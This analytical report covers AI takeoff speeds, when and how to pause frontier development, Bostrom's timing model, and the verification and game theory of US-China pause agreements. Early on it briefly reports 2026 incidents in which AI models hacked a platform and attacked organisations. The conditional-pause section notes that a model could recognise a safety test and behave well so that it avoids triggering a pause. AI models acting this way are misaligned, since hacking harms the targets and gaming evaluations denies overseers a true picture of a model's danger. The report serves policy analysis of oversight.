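Legislators rarely impose expensive limits on an industry before something goes wrong. In a slow takeoff, problems tend to appear in weaker systems first, and some of those systems will probably cause harm that people outside the companies can see. Each incident gives politicians a reason to act and evidence of what kind of rule might have prevented it. In a fast takeoff, the first serious incident may come only weeks or months before the decisive period.

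The benefit depends on how long it takes for alarm to lead to an agreement. In 2023, an analyst estimated this for a US-Chinese agreement to prohibit dangerous training runs. The analyst assumed that leaders and the public in both countries were alarmed enough to consider extreme measures, and that a dedicated campaign was pushing for the agreement. Under those conditions, the analyst gave a 40% chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously. If they did, the analyst estimated that they would sign about four years after the alarm, with a 90% range of two to eight years.

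If the remaining 10% is split evenly below and above that range, the chance of a signature within two years of the alarm is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. The chance within fifteen years is close to 40%. These are one person's guesses, adjusted from five groups of comparable cases, and a signed agreement still needs enforcement. The difference between 2% and 40% is still proportionally larger than the difference between 5% and 60% in the worked example. If the alarm came at the start of takeoff, a one-year takeoff would end before the earliest date in the analyst's range, and a six-year takeoff would cover most of the range.

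Warnings can also make matters worse. If an incident shows that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, a government may conclude that it has to get the technology before its rivals do.

### The test of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test involving about 700 agents. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations. The argument for slow takeoff relies on visible warnings like these, and public concern was high in the following months. In a September poll cited in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to an exit poll in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New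 Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though they may have been as concerned about electricity bills as about rogue agents.

No new binding limits have followed. In September, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing good practice for testing advanced models and setting up a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

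In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. The new majority takes over in January 2027, but Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that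 many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. On a two-year AI timeline, laws passed after those elections would come too late.

Five months is a short time by historical standards, although these events could support the view that warnings produce talk rather than limits. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the report of ozone loss over Antarctica. At that pace, governments would agree on binding limits between April 2027 and November 2028. If they have agreed on none by the end of 2028, the case that warnings build effective political will becomes much weaker.

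Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A worse one might bring a stronger reaction. The EU could at least demand answers within months because it had already passed its law.

### Crises and rushed laws

Governments may act faster than usual when they are frightened. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to a limited ban on nuclear tests, which their diplomats had argued about since 1955. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took ten weeks to pass a law putting airport screening under federal control, and the new agency had its own screeners in place a year later. If an AI disaster caused comparable alarm, governments might complete the first three steps in a few weeks. People with short timelines could then reasonably think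 new laws are more likely to arrive in time than the AI Act's schedule implies.

That kind of speed helps less with the last two steps. The airport agency could buy existing scanners and hire people who had done the job for private firms, but an AI regulator would have much less equipment and expertise to draw on. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, relies on outside evaluators who would regularly review each developer and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Congress could pass such a bill quickly, but it could not quickly produce evaluators who can tell whether a model might escape its developer's control. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful.

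The EU has a similar problem even with its law in place. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to European leaders in which the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build its own capacity to verify those claims, including those about computing power and test results.

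Some monitoring tools take years to put in place, however much political support they have. Monitoring training through chips requires engineers to design a mechanism and governments to mandate it before manufacturers build it into new chips. It would then take several more years for those chips to make up most of the world's computing power. Inspections of large training runs don't require new chips, so they could start sooner if trained staff were available.

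Another response to slow lawmaking is to slow the technology. Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns for a halt to all frontier AI development, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But a mandatory halt would itself need a law, and one that included China would need an agreement, which might not hold. Before a crisis, negotiators can at least draft an agreement, as the test-ban diplomats did, and regulators can recruit inspectors and try out monitoring equipment. If they wait until after the crisis, a law that passes in weeks may still take a year or more to enforce, and a fast takeoff could be over by then.

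## When a pause buys the most safety

People who want a pause can ask for one now or prepare one for later. The timing matters because a month of delay may add far more safety at one moment than at another. If developers stopped today, safety researchers could study only today's models, which are forerunners of the systems they fear. If developers stopped during takeoff, researchers could work on the dangerous systems themselves, provided someone could still arrange the pause in time. This comparison assumes for now that every developer stops when asked, since whether rivals would comply is a separate problem.

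### Why a late month may be worth more

Before takeoff, researchers have to guess what the dangerous systems will look like. They can study weaker models and develop methods that might carry over, but they cannot test those methods on the dangerous systems themselves. Once such a system exists, they can run it in confinement, provoke failures, change the system and try again. They can also use AI to do much of the research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects a burst of safety progress at that stage, which he calls a "safety windfall".

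Some opponents of an early pause say that researchers have made little progress when they had no strong models to test. One argued in 2023 that the theory written before modern language models had shown very little about how to align powerful AI, and that a pause would bring back the same kind of speculation.

All of this assumes that experiments can solve the problem. If the problem is at level 8 of the difficulty scale described earlier, they cannot, and years before takeoff would be much more valuable. Those years also help governments more than researchers, because AI can speed up research but can do little to speed up a ratification vote.

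Waiting is also more dangerous during takeoff. Bostrom notes that systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes of great-power rivalry enough to start a war. A late pause may therefore have to be short, even if each month of it improves safety more than a month of an earlier pause would.

### How a pause builds up an overhang

AI progress depends on chips, on algorithms, and on large training runs that put the two together. If a pause stops only the large training runs, an overhang builds up in these steps:

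1. Manufacturers keep making chips, and each generation performs more computation for the same money.
2. Companies keep installing the chips, because they can still earn money by running their existing models.
3. Researchers keep finding better algorithms through small experiments.
4. When the pause ends, a developer combines several years of saved-up improvements in its next large training run.
5. The resulting model is much stronger than the last one, and nobody has tested or lived with the models that would normally have come in between.

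Suppose the computing power in the largest training run would normally quadruple every year. Over three years, developers would train models with 4, 16 and 64 times today's computing power. After a three-year pause in which the supply of chips kept growing, they could go straight to the 64-fold model. But if companies kept their budgets flat because they couldn't train new models, and chips improved by only 40% a year, the same budget would buy 2.7 times today's computing power. The size of the overhang therefore depends heavily on whether investment continues during the pause, and an agreement that also limited chips would reduce it.

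An overhang reduces the time gained from a pause. One commentator guessed that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress. On that guess, if only hardware keeps improving, a six-month pause delays advanced AI by three months. Researchers gain six months with today's models but lose three months with more advanced ones. More generally, if a fraction f of normal progress continues during the pause, researchers lose f months later for each month they gain now. The trade is worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than 1/f months now, or two months when f is one half.

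This calculation assumes that the lost months would have fallen in the more valuable period. If developers use up the overhang soon after the pause, well before takeoff, the loss matters less. They could also pause again later.

### Arriving early to slow the takeoff

If a long wait makes takeoff faster, an early arrival might make it slower. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this claim in 2023, when he wrote that many people at the company thought a slow takeoff with short timelines was the safest combination. The essay mentioned earlier on that combination reconstructs the argument, although its two writers do not fully accept it.

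They concede that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be safer, since people would have just as much time during takeoff and more before it. But they argue that a slow takeoff is less likely after a long wait. More computing power might have accumulated, and more companies and countries might be competing, making it harder to agree to go slowly. In 2023 the leading developers were few, Western and, at least in public, concerned about safety. If time during takeoff is much more valuable than time before it, giving up some years now could be worthwhile. A leading company might even be right to use all the computing power it can get, to keep an overhang from building up.

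The usual reply is that companies can bring AGI forward but cannot choose how fast takeoff will be, because that depends mostly on the technology. One commentator guessed humanity's chance of survival in two cases. If takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, the chance is 1% without acceleration and zero with it. If overhangs largely determine the speed and alignment is merely tricky, acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the guess of 50%, so anyone who doubts that acceleration would help so much has little reason to take the risk.

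Events since 2023 have weakened several of the premises. One premise is that computing power is a stock that fast progress uses up, but investors have also paid for more chips because models improved. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Even a takeoff as early as 2028 would begin with far more computing power than one in 2023 would have had, so Kokotajlo's reason for expecting a late takeoff to be fast could apply to an early one too.

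Faster progress doesn't seem to point to a slower takeoff either. In the AI Futures Project simulations described earlier, a strongly accelerating takeoff was about twice as common in runs where AI took over coding by 2027 as in all runs. The leading developers are also no longer all Western, because Chinese companies have become serious competitors. Agreement is therefore harder now than the argument assumed, though it might be harder still in ten years.

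### The two mixed cases

The combinations that Altman's claim sets against each other favour different paths. The durations below are invented to show why.

| | Short timeline, slow takeoff | Long timeline, fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time before takeoff | 2 years | 15 years |
| Length of takeoff | 5 years | 6 months |
| Total time before superintelligence | 7 years | 15.5 years |
| Six-month rounds of testing and repair during takeoff | 10 | 1 |

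Governments do better in the long, fast case than in the short, slow one. A treaty that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be in force with years to spare in the long case but would come too late in the short one. In the short case, a law that took as long as the AI Act, counting from the first policy paper, would become enforceable about six months before superintelligence, when most of the takeoff had already happened.

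For iterative alignment, which case is safer depends on how much more a year of research is worth during takeoff than before it. If a year during takeoff is worth k years beforehand, the short, slow case provides the equivalent of 2 + 5k years of pre-takeoff research, and the long, fast case provides 15 + 0.5k. The short, slow case is better if k is above about 2.9. People who agree about both timelines and takeoff speeds can therefore disagree about which case is safer if they give k different values.

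The best time to pause also depends on takeoff speed. In a five-year takeoff, people would have time to notice a danger, argue about it and stop partway through, but in a six-month takeoff they would have to carry out a decision they had made beforehand.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom replaces the single value k with a rate of safety progress for each period, and calculates how long developers should wait before launching superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people now alive, and this assumption strongly affects the results.

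The simplest version has four inputs. The first is how long people now alive would live without superintelligence, which is 40 more years on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year. The second is life expectancy if a launch succeeds, which is about 1,400 years because medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The third is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and the fourth is the share of that risk that safety research removes each year.

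If the only choice were to launch now or never, a launch with risk x would lengthen the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should accept such a risk, since developers could usually reduce it by waiting.

The value of waiting depends on how much risk remains. Suppose research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If the risk is 50%, a year's delay raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. That is a tenth more, for a delay that costs about 2.5% of people their lives. If the risk is 20%, the chance rises from 80% to 82%, a gain of only 2.5%, which roughly equals the cost. More exactly, waiting pays until the risk falls to:

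(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate of safety progress, equal to −ln(1 − g) if research removes a share g of the risk each year. When g is 10%, the threshold is about 18.6%. Developers who start at a risk of 50% should then wait 9.4 years, and those who start at 20% should wait eight months.

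The fuller version lets the rate of safety progress vary. It again measures time from when AGI is ready to deploy, which is roughly the end of the timeline as defined here, although Bostrom leaves AGI undefined. The last column converts his yearly rates to monthly ones.

| Period | Assumed length | Risk removed per year | Risk removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is ready | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
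| Initial burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 9.5% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
| Long tail | No limit | 2% | 0.2% |

At the lower rate of early progress, one month of work during the initial burst removes as much risk as nearly two years of work before AGI. Bostrom assumes these rates and supports them with the argument about studying the real system, not with measurements.

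This version also discounts the future by 3% a year, counts a year of life after a successful launch as twice as good as one now, and includes some risk aversion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best pause, counted from when AGI is ready, for many combinations of inputs. The results below use a rate of 5% both before AGI and during the period of slower progress. The initial risk is the chance of catastrophe if somebody launched AGI today.

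| Time until AGI is ready | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 20 years | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Shorter timelines tend to call for longer pauses, because researchers have removed less of the risk by the time AGI arrives. Several of the recommended pauses match the assumed lengths of the periods of safety progress, because it is often best to launch just as progress slows. The initial burst ends after 3.6 months, fast progress after 1.3 years and slower progress after 6.3 years. If the burst lasted a year instead of 3.6 months, many of the recommended pauses would change.

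Bostrom also considers what happens if developers can speed up the arrival of AGI. In the five-year case with an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. If the initial risk is 80%, speeding up no longer helps. He sums up the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice resembles Altman's position but rests on different reasons, because Bostrom's model does not link early arrival to a slower takeoff.

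Bostrom's rates don't clearly favour the short timeline with a slow takeoff, either. Because progress is fastest at the start, the first six months after AGI would be worth about eight years of earlier work, while the first five years would be worth only about 16. Including the years before takeoff, the long timeline with a fast takeoff provides the equivalent of 23 ordinary years of research, and the short timeline with a slow takeoff provides 18. But these rates describe a pause, in which researchers keep working on much the same system. In a takeoff, stronger systems keep replacing older ones, and each could bring new dangers as well as a new burst of progress. A slow takeoff might therefore be much more valuable than this calculation implies.

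### Whose interests the model counts

In the model, extinction is bad only because it shortens the lives of people now alive. A 20% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 20% of the population. Bostrom accepts this equivalence in a footnote. Most people would probably see a large difference, because survivors in the second case could rebuild and have descendants. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

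Even slight concern for future generations changes the results. In the simple version, with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best delay is about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. One reader of the paper suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. By Bostrom's formula, they could then wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

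In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the model also leaves out much of what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The disclaimers in Bostrom's paper don't reassure him, because policymakers could still treat that paper as a reason to hurry.

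Other critics point out that the model assigns no probability to a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. Such a breakthrough would weaken the main reason for haste. Bostrom does test its effect. If the death rate before launch fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause in the five-year case with a 50% initial risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3.

These objections mostly concern how long a pause should last and whether anyone should hurry towards AGI. They do little to weaken the case for a late pause, since someone who cares about future generations would also want to pause during the months when research removes the most risk. But that person would have much less reason to hurry, because the windfall would still be available if AGI arrived later.

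### Pauses that begin when a test shows danger

A late pause requires a way to decide when to start it. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued for regulations that would make developers stop increasing a system's capability once standard tests showed it had become too dangerous. They could continue only after giving good evidence that the danger would not materialize. One possible trigger was a system's ability to copy itself and operate without human help, which might be tested by whether it could complete 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

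He compared a conditional pause with an immediate ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He thought a conditional pause would give researchers stronger models to study and would probably last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. It would also be easier to adopt, since no company would have to stop anything it was already doing, and few people would defend building a system that tests had shown to be very dangerous. He granted that an immediate ban is easier to explain and harder for companies to game.

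A critic replied that negotiators need years to prepare an agreement, so waiting for alarming results before starting would leave too little time. This objection affects when governments should pass the rule more than what it should contain, since they could adopt a conditional pause well before any model triggers it. On a two-year timeline, though, a new law would probably not be enforceable in time, and the companies would have to decide whether to pause. Some of them paused parts of their own work after the incidents of 2026.

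Bostrom models developers who start without knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or somewhere in between, and who run a test each time research has removed another fifth of the risk. With AGI five years away and the slower rates of progress, using the test results lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another case, with AGI available immediately, the tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers can launch sooner when the results are good. The improvements are modest partly because he assumes tests so weak that a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each one four times out of five.

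A fast takeoff creates a different problem, because the pause may be triggered too late. Suppose developers and regulators need three months to run a test, argue about the result and stop the work. In the accelerating example from the first section, where the ratio is 0.7, the first doubling of research speed takes six months, but the fifth, sixth and seventh together take only slightly more than three. If the test started at the beginning of the fifth doubling, research could be almost eight times as fast by the time the pause began. With a ratio of 1.2, the fifth doubling alone takes about a year, so the same delay matters much less.

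An overhang makes the problem worse, since a single large training run could take a model from well below the threshold to far above it. Shah wanted developers to test a model after training it, but by then a dangerous system would already exist. A model that recognizes the test and behaves well might never trigger the pause.

Regulators can allow for the delay by setting a lower threshold, and Shah's proposal includes some room for error. He suggested, for example, that developers could stop once a model passed at least ten of a set of tests then in use. Models have improved so much since 2023 that some may well have crossed that line already, yet no government has adopted the rule. If takeoff is fast enough, a safe threshold could be close to or below what current models can do, and a conditional pause would have to begin immediately. Supporters of conditional pauses may therefore disagree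 about whether to stop now because they expect different takeoff speeds.

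## Whether rivals can keep a pause long enough

A government that halts its own companies has to worry that a rival will carry on, openly or in secret. The case for a late pause left out this risk because it assumed that every developer stops when asked. How long the government can safely keep the pause depends on two lengths of time. The first, catch-up time, is how long a halted leader would stay ahead of a rival that keeps going. The second, the response window, is how long a country has to detect and answer a rival's secret breach of a joint pause. Both can shrink during a pause even if everyone keeps to it.

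### Two proposals for a joint pause

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Plan A, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They raise a shared limit on AI capability until 2035, when AI systems match the top human experts, and then pause at that level until 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this scenario.

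The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, published a stricter draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping before AI can automate AI research.

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
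|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 2035, at the level of top human experts | When the agreement takes effect |
| Length | Five years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades |
| Training | Only in audited data centres, under a shared ceiling | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Research | Companies publish almost everything | Governments prohibit work that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect |
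| Response to a breach | Destruction of data centres built since the agreement | Sanctions, and disruption of the project if necessary |

The MIRI limit applies to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows.

Plan A follows the reasoning for a late pause. Researchers would spend the five years working on alignment with the help of AI systems as capable as the best human scientists. The MIRI draft gives up that help so that nobody has to rely on such systems before knowing how to align them.

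The two plans' opposite rules on research reflect a shared weakness, which is that inspectors can find dangerous projects only while those projects need thousands of specialized chips. In the discussion below AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that open research would probably lead to an algorithm that needs only modest hardware, after which limits on data centres would achieve little. A defender replied that Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms. Another participant pointed out that secrecy is a problem too, because if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

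Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan happens. Together these figures give a roughly 4% to 17% chance that the plan happens and prevents catastrophe. Plan A would therefore rank low if paths are judged by how likely they are to happen, but high if they are judged by how likely they are to work once in place. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

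### Counting chips and checking what they do

To verify a pause, each country has to know where the other's chips are and what they are computing. Most chips are easy to find because they sit in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. Plan A's designers estimate that these two methods would account for 98.5% of existing chips (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). New chips come from only a few factories, where both countries would station auditors.

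Inspectors could begin this work immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes them counting chips and installing security cameras to make sure none leave. But they would need access to the buildings, and the Soviet Union refused that kind of access during the test-ban talks.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Companies would still run finished models for customers during a pause, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's network and later repeating a random sample of the computations on isolated machines. A small sample can be enough. If a company ran 1,000 forbidden computations and inspectors repeated one in every 200 computations at random, it would escape detection less than 1% of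 the time.

Inspectors could also limit how fast chips send data to one another. Chips training a model together exchange very large updates, while chips serving customers mostly send text. At ten megabytes a second, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day to send. *Article VII* of MIRI's treaty text permits such limits and requires chips to stay off if inspectors cannot verify their use.

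Some of this equipment does not exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. That is little compared with what companies spend on AI, so the delay could matter more than the price if timelines are short. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

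The remaining 1.5% of chips could support a secret project. Plan A's designers calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason they want the pause to end by 2040. This estimate is weak evidence, because *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Even with perfect inspection, the two governments would still have to decide when AI is safe enough to end the pause, and they may well disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor all computing but gives them no procedure for making decisions.

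### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates about a year, although it puts the current American lead at only four to eight months. The estimates differ partly because a follower slows down once it has nobody to learn from.

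*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) turns this idea into a formula. Gan, an economist, used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the results. The model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at a rate *a*, and through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader by reading papers, copying methods or stealing secrets. Diffusion closes a share *d* of the gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

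Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. A gap of size G then shrinks by a + dG a month. After t months it is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Setting it to zero gives e^(dT*) = 1 + dG₀/a, where T* is the catch-up time. Writing u for dG₀/a, the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research, gives:

T* = ln(1 + u) / d

For example, suppose the follower gains one point a month from its own research, the gap is 29.4 points, and d is 13.3% a month. Diffusion adds 3.9 points in the first month, so the follower starts at 4.9 points a month. Diffusion fades as the gap narrows, and the follower slows to one point a month by the time it catches up. By the formula, catching up takes ln(4.9) / 0.133, or about 12 months, compared with six months if the follower kept its starting speed.

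In Gan's full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its systems improve. The model implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, given a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Nobody has measured this share, and Gan calculated it from AI Futures Project's estimates, so it is only as reliable as they are. If the true share is lower, a halted leader has less time before the follower catches up.

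The leader can lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up by protecting its secrets or restricting the follower's chips. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months in the full model, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. AI Futures Project makes a related argument for starting with American regulation, since slower American progress leaves Chinese companies with less to copy.

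A leader can also slow down without stopping, but the effect depends on when it slows. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader halts for 12 months at the start of takeoff and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If a rule instead caps the leader's risk each month, the chance rises to 97%, even though the leader's own systems become safer. The rule slows the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, which lets the follower catch up, and the follower's systems are by then very capable but less safe. A government that makes its own companies safer in this way could therefore increase the overall risk.

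### Why the response window shrinks

If both countries pause, neither learns anything new from the other's frontier and the gap stays the same. But their supply of chips can keep growing. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, this doubles research capacity only once a year. If the follower breaks the agreement after a year, it resumes from where it stopped but does its own research twice as fast.

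In the formula, a has doubled while d and G₀ have not changed, so u falls by half. The catch-up time in the simple example drops from 12 months to 8.2, and to 5.1 after two years. Gan's full model gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. An overhang therefore builds up under the agreement, though an observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change.

Inspection standards therefore have to tighten as the pause goes on. A leader that can detect a breach and restart within ten months is safe at the beginning. A year later, the same response would come more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

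How far this applies to Plan A depends on which chips a cheater could use. In Gan's model, the follower secretly restarts its whole national programme, using all the new chips it has acquired. Under Plan A, inspectors would watch nearly all of those chips, and a secret programme would have only the ones it had hidden at the start. This helps to explain why one calculation gives a cheater less than a year and the other more than a decade. If verification works as intended, the window should shrink much more slowly than in Gan's model. Gan's assumption would be closer to the truth if a country could seize its monitored data centres and use them before anyone responded.

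Another way to slow the decline is to limit the supply of chips. One participant in the discussion of Plan A proposed a variant that would do this while letting research on algorithms continue, and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years. The variant would also leave less unused computing power for a race if the agreement collapsed. Plan A allows computing power to keep growing, so it calls for destroying new data centres if the agreement collapses.

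### When both countries would rather comply

Even a long response window does not guarantee that a country will keep its word. Gan asks when both governments would voluntarily join an agreement and then comply with it. Each government gets one of four payoffs:

- 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it
- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

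Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they race. With inspections, if one country advances and the other catches it in time, the first gets a payoff of only 1.0, because its rival restarts and the race resumes. The threat to restart is believable because racing is better for the rival than waiting while the other side advances.

Suppose a country that cheats has probability p of being caught in time. Its expected payoff from cheating is 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p, which is no better than the 2.5 from complying if p is at least 32%. When countries have less time to respond, they need more intensive monitoring to reach that probability. But each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), and it will refuse the agreement if the burden of monitoring exceeds that gain.

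In Gan's model, an agreement can therefore hold only if inspections thorough enough to make cheating unprofitable cost each country no more than it gains by pausing instead of racing. In symbols, the condition for each country is:

ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / k

B, C and R are the payoffs from a successful breach, cooperation and a race. The response window in months is w, and k is the cost of enough monitoring to produce an average of one finding a month when there is something to find, which Gan sets at 27. The logarithm is 0.383 and the right side is 0.0556, so the window has to be at least 6.9 months.

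The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for them. The table shows how this date changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Window needed | Both can cooperate until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
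| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 months | Month 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. Each government then has less reason to cheat and is willing to spend more on inspections. Unlike the other dates, the date of 31.8 months is explained by the scheduled end of the pause. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, so by month 31.8 a cheater has too little time left to catch up before the leader restarts.

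The same reasoning suggests that a pause might last if it has a fixed end date. If the main example's pause were set to end at about month 26, only seven months would remain at month 18.9, about as long as a cheater would need, so a pause of up to 26 months might hold to the end. This is only a rough guide, because Gan's game does not fully cover breaches that a scheduled restart interrupts. The much longer pauses proposed by Plan A (five years) and MIRI (possibly decades) would need cheaper inspections, slower growth in computing power or stronger reasons to cooperate.

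The payoffs are invented, and the dates depend heavily on them. Gan also runs the game with the much higher catastrophe risks used in the rest of the model. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the window is too short again. An agreement that looks workable for a year and a half under one set of risks works for about four months under another. The window's tendency to shrink is a much firmer result than any particular date.

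Deterrence in this model also provides limited protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for even on the first day. The model counts only the money spent on inspections, though governments may care more about the military and commercial secrets that inspectors could learn.

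### Rivals that become more equal

The main example has a clear leader, whose rival needs a year to catch up. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. These two could never make an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

If the rivals are also equal in capability, the one that cheats is ahead immediately. How long they can cooperate then depends on how large a secret lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in the first 12 months of takeoff, both countries can cooperate until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, they cannot cooperate at all.

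This creates a difficulty for Plan A, which lets other companies and countries catch up so that no single group controls the most powerful AI. By 2035, several countries would have systems at the same level. Open research would help them match one another's safety work, which makes cooperation more attractive, but there would no longer be a gap between rivals to give them time to respond. Gan's figures don't apply directly, because both countries in the model pause at the start of takeoff, when AI has just taken over coding, while Plan A pauses when Gan's takeoff ends. The model still gives a reason to think that Plan A depends more on its inspectors than an agreement with a clear leader would.

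### Slow takeoff and the value of a fixed pause

Gan defines takeoff as the period from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Both points come earlier than the ones this report uses. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months in the main case and 36 months in a slower one. In both cases, Gan assumes a 75% chance that the leader's systems cause a catastrophe if the leader goes at full speed. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe from either country's systems.

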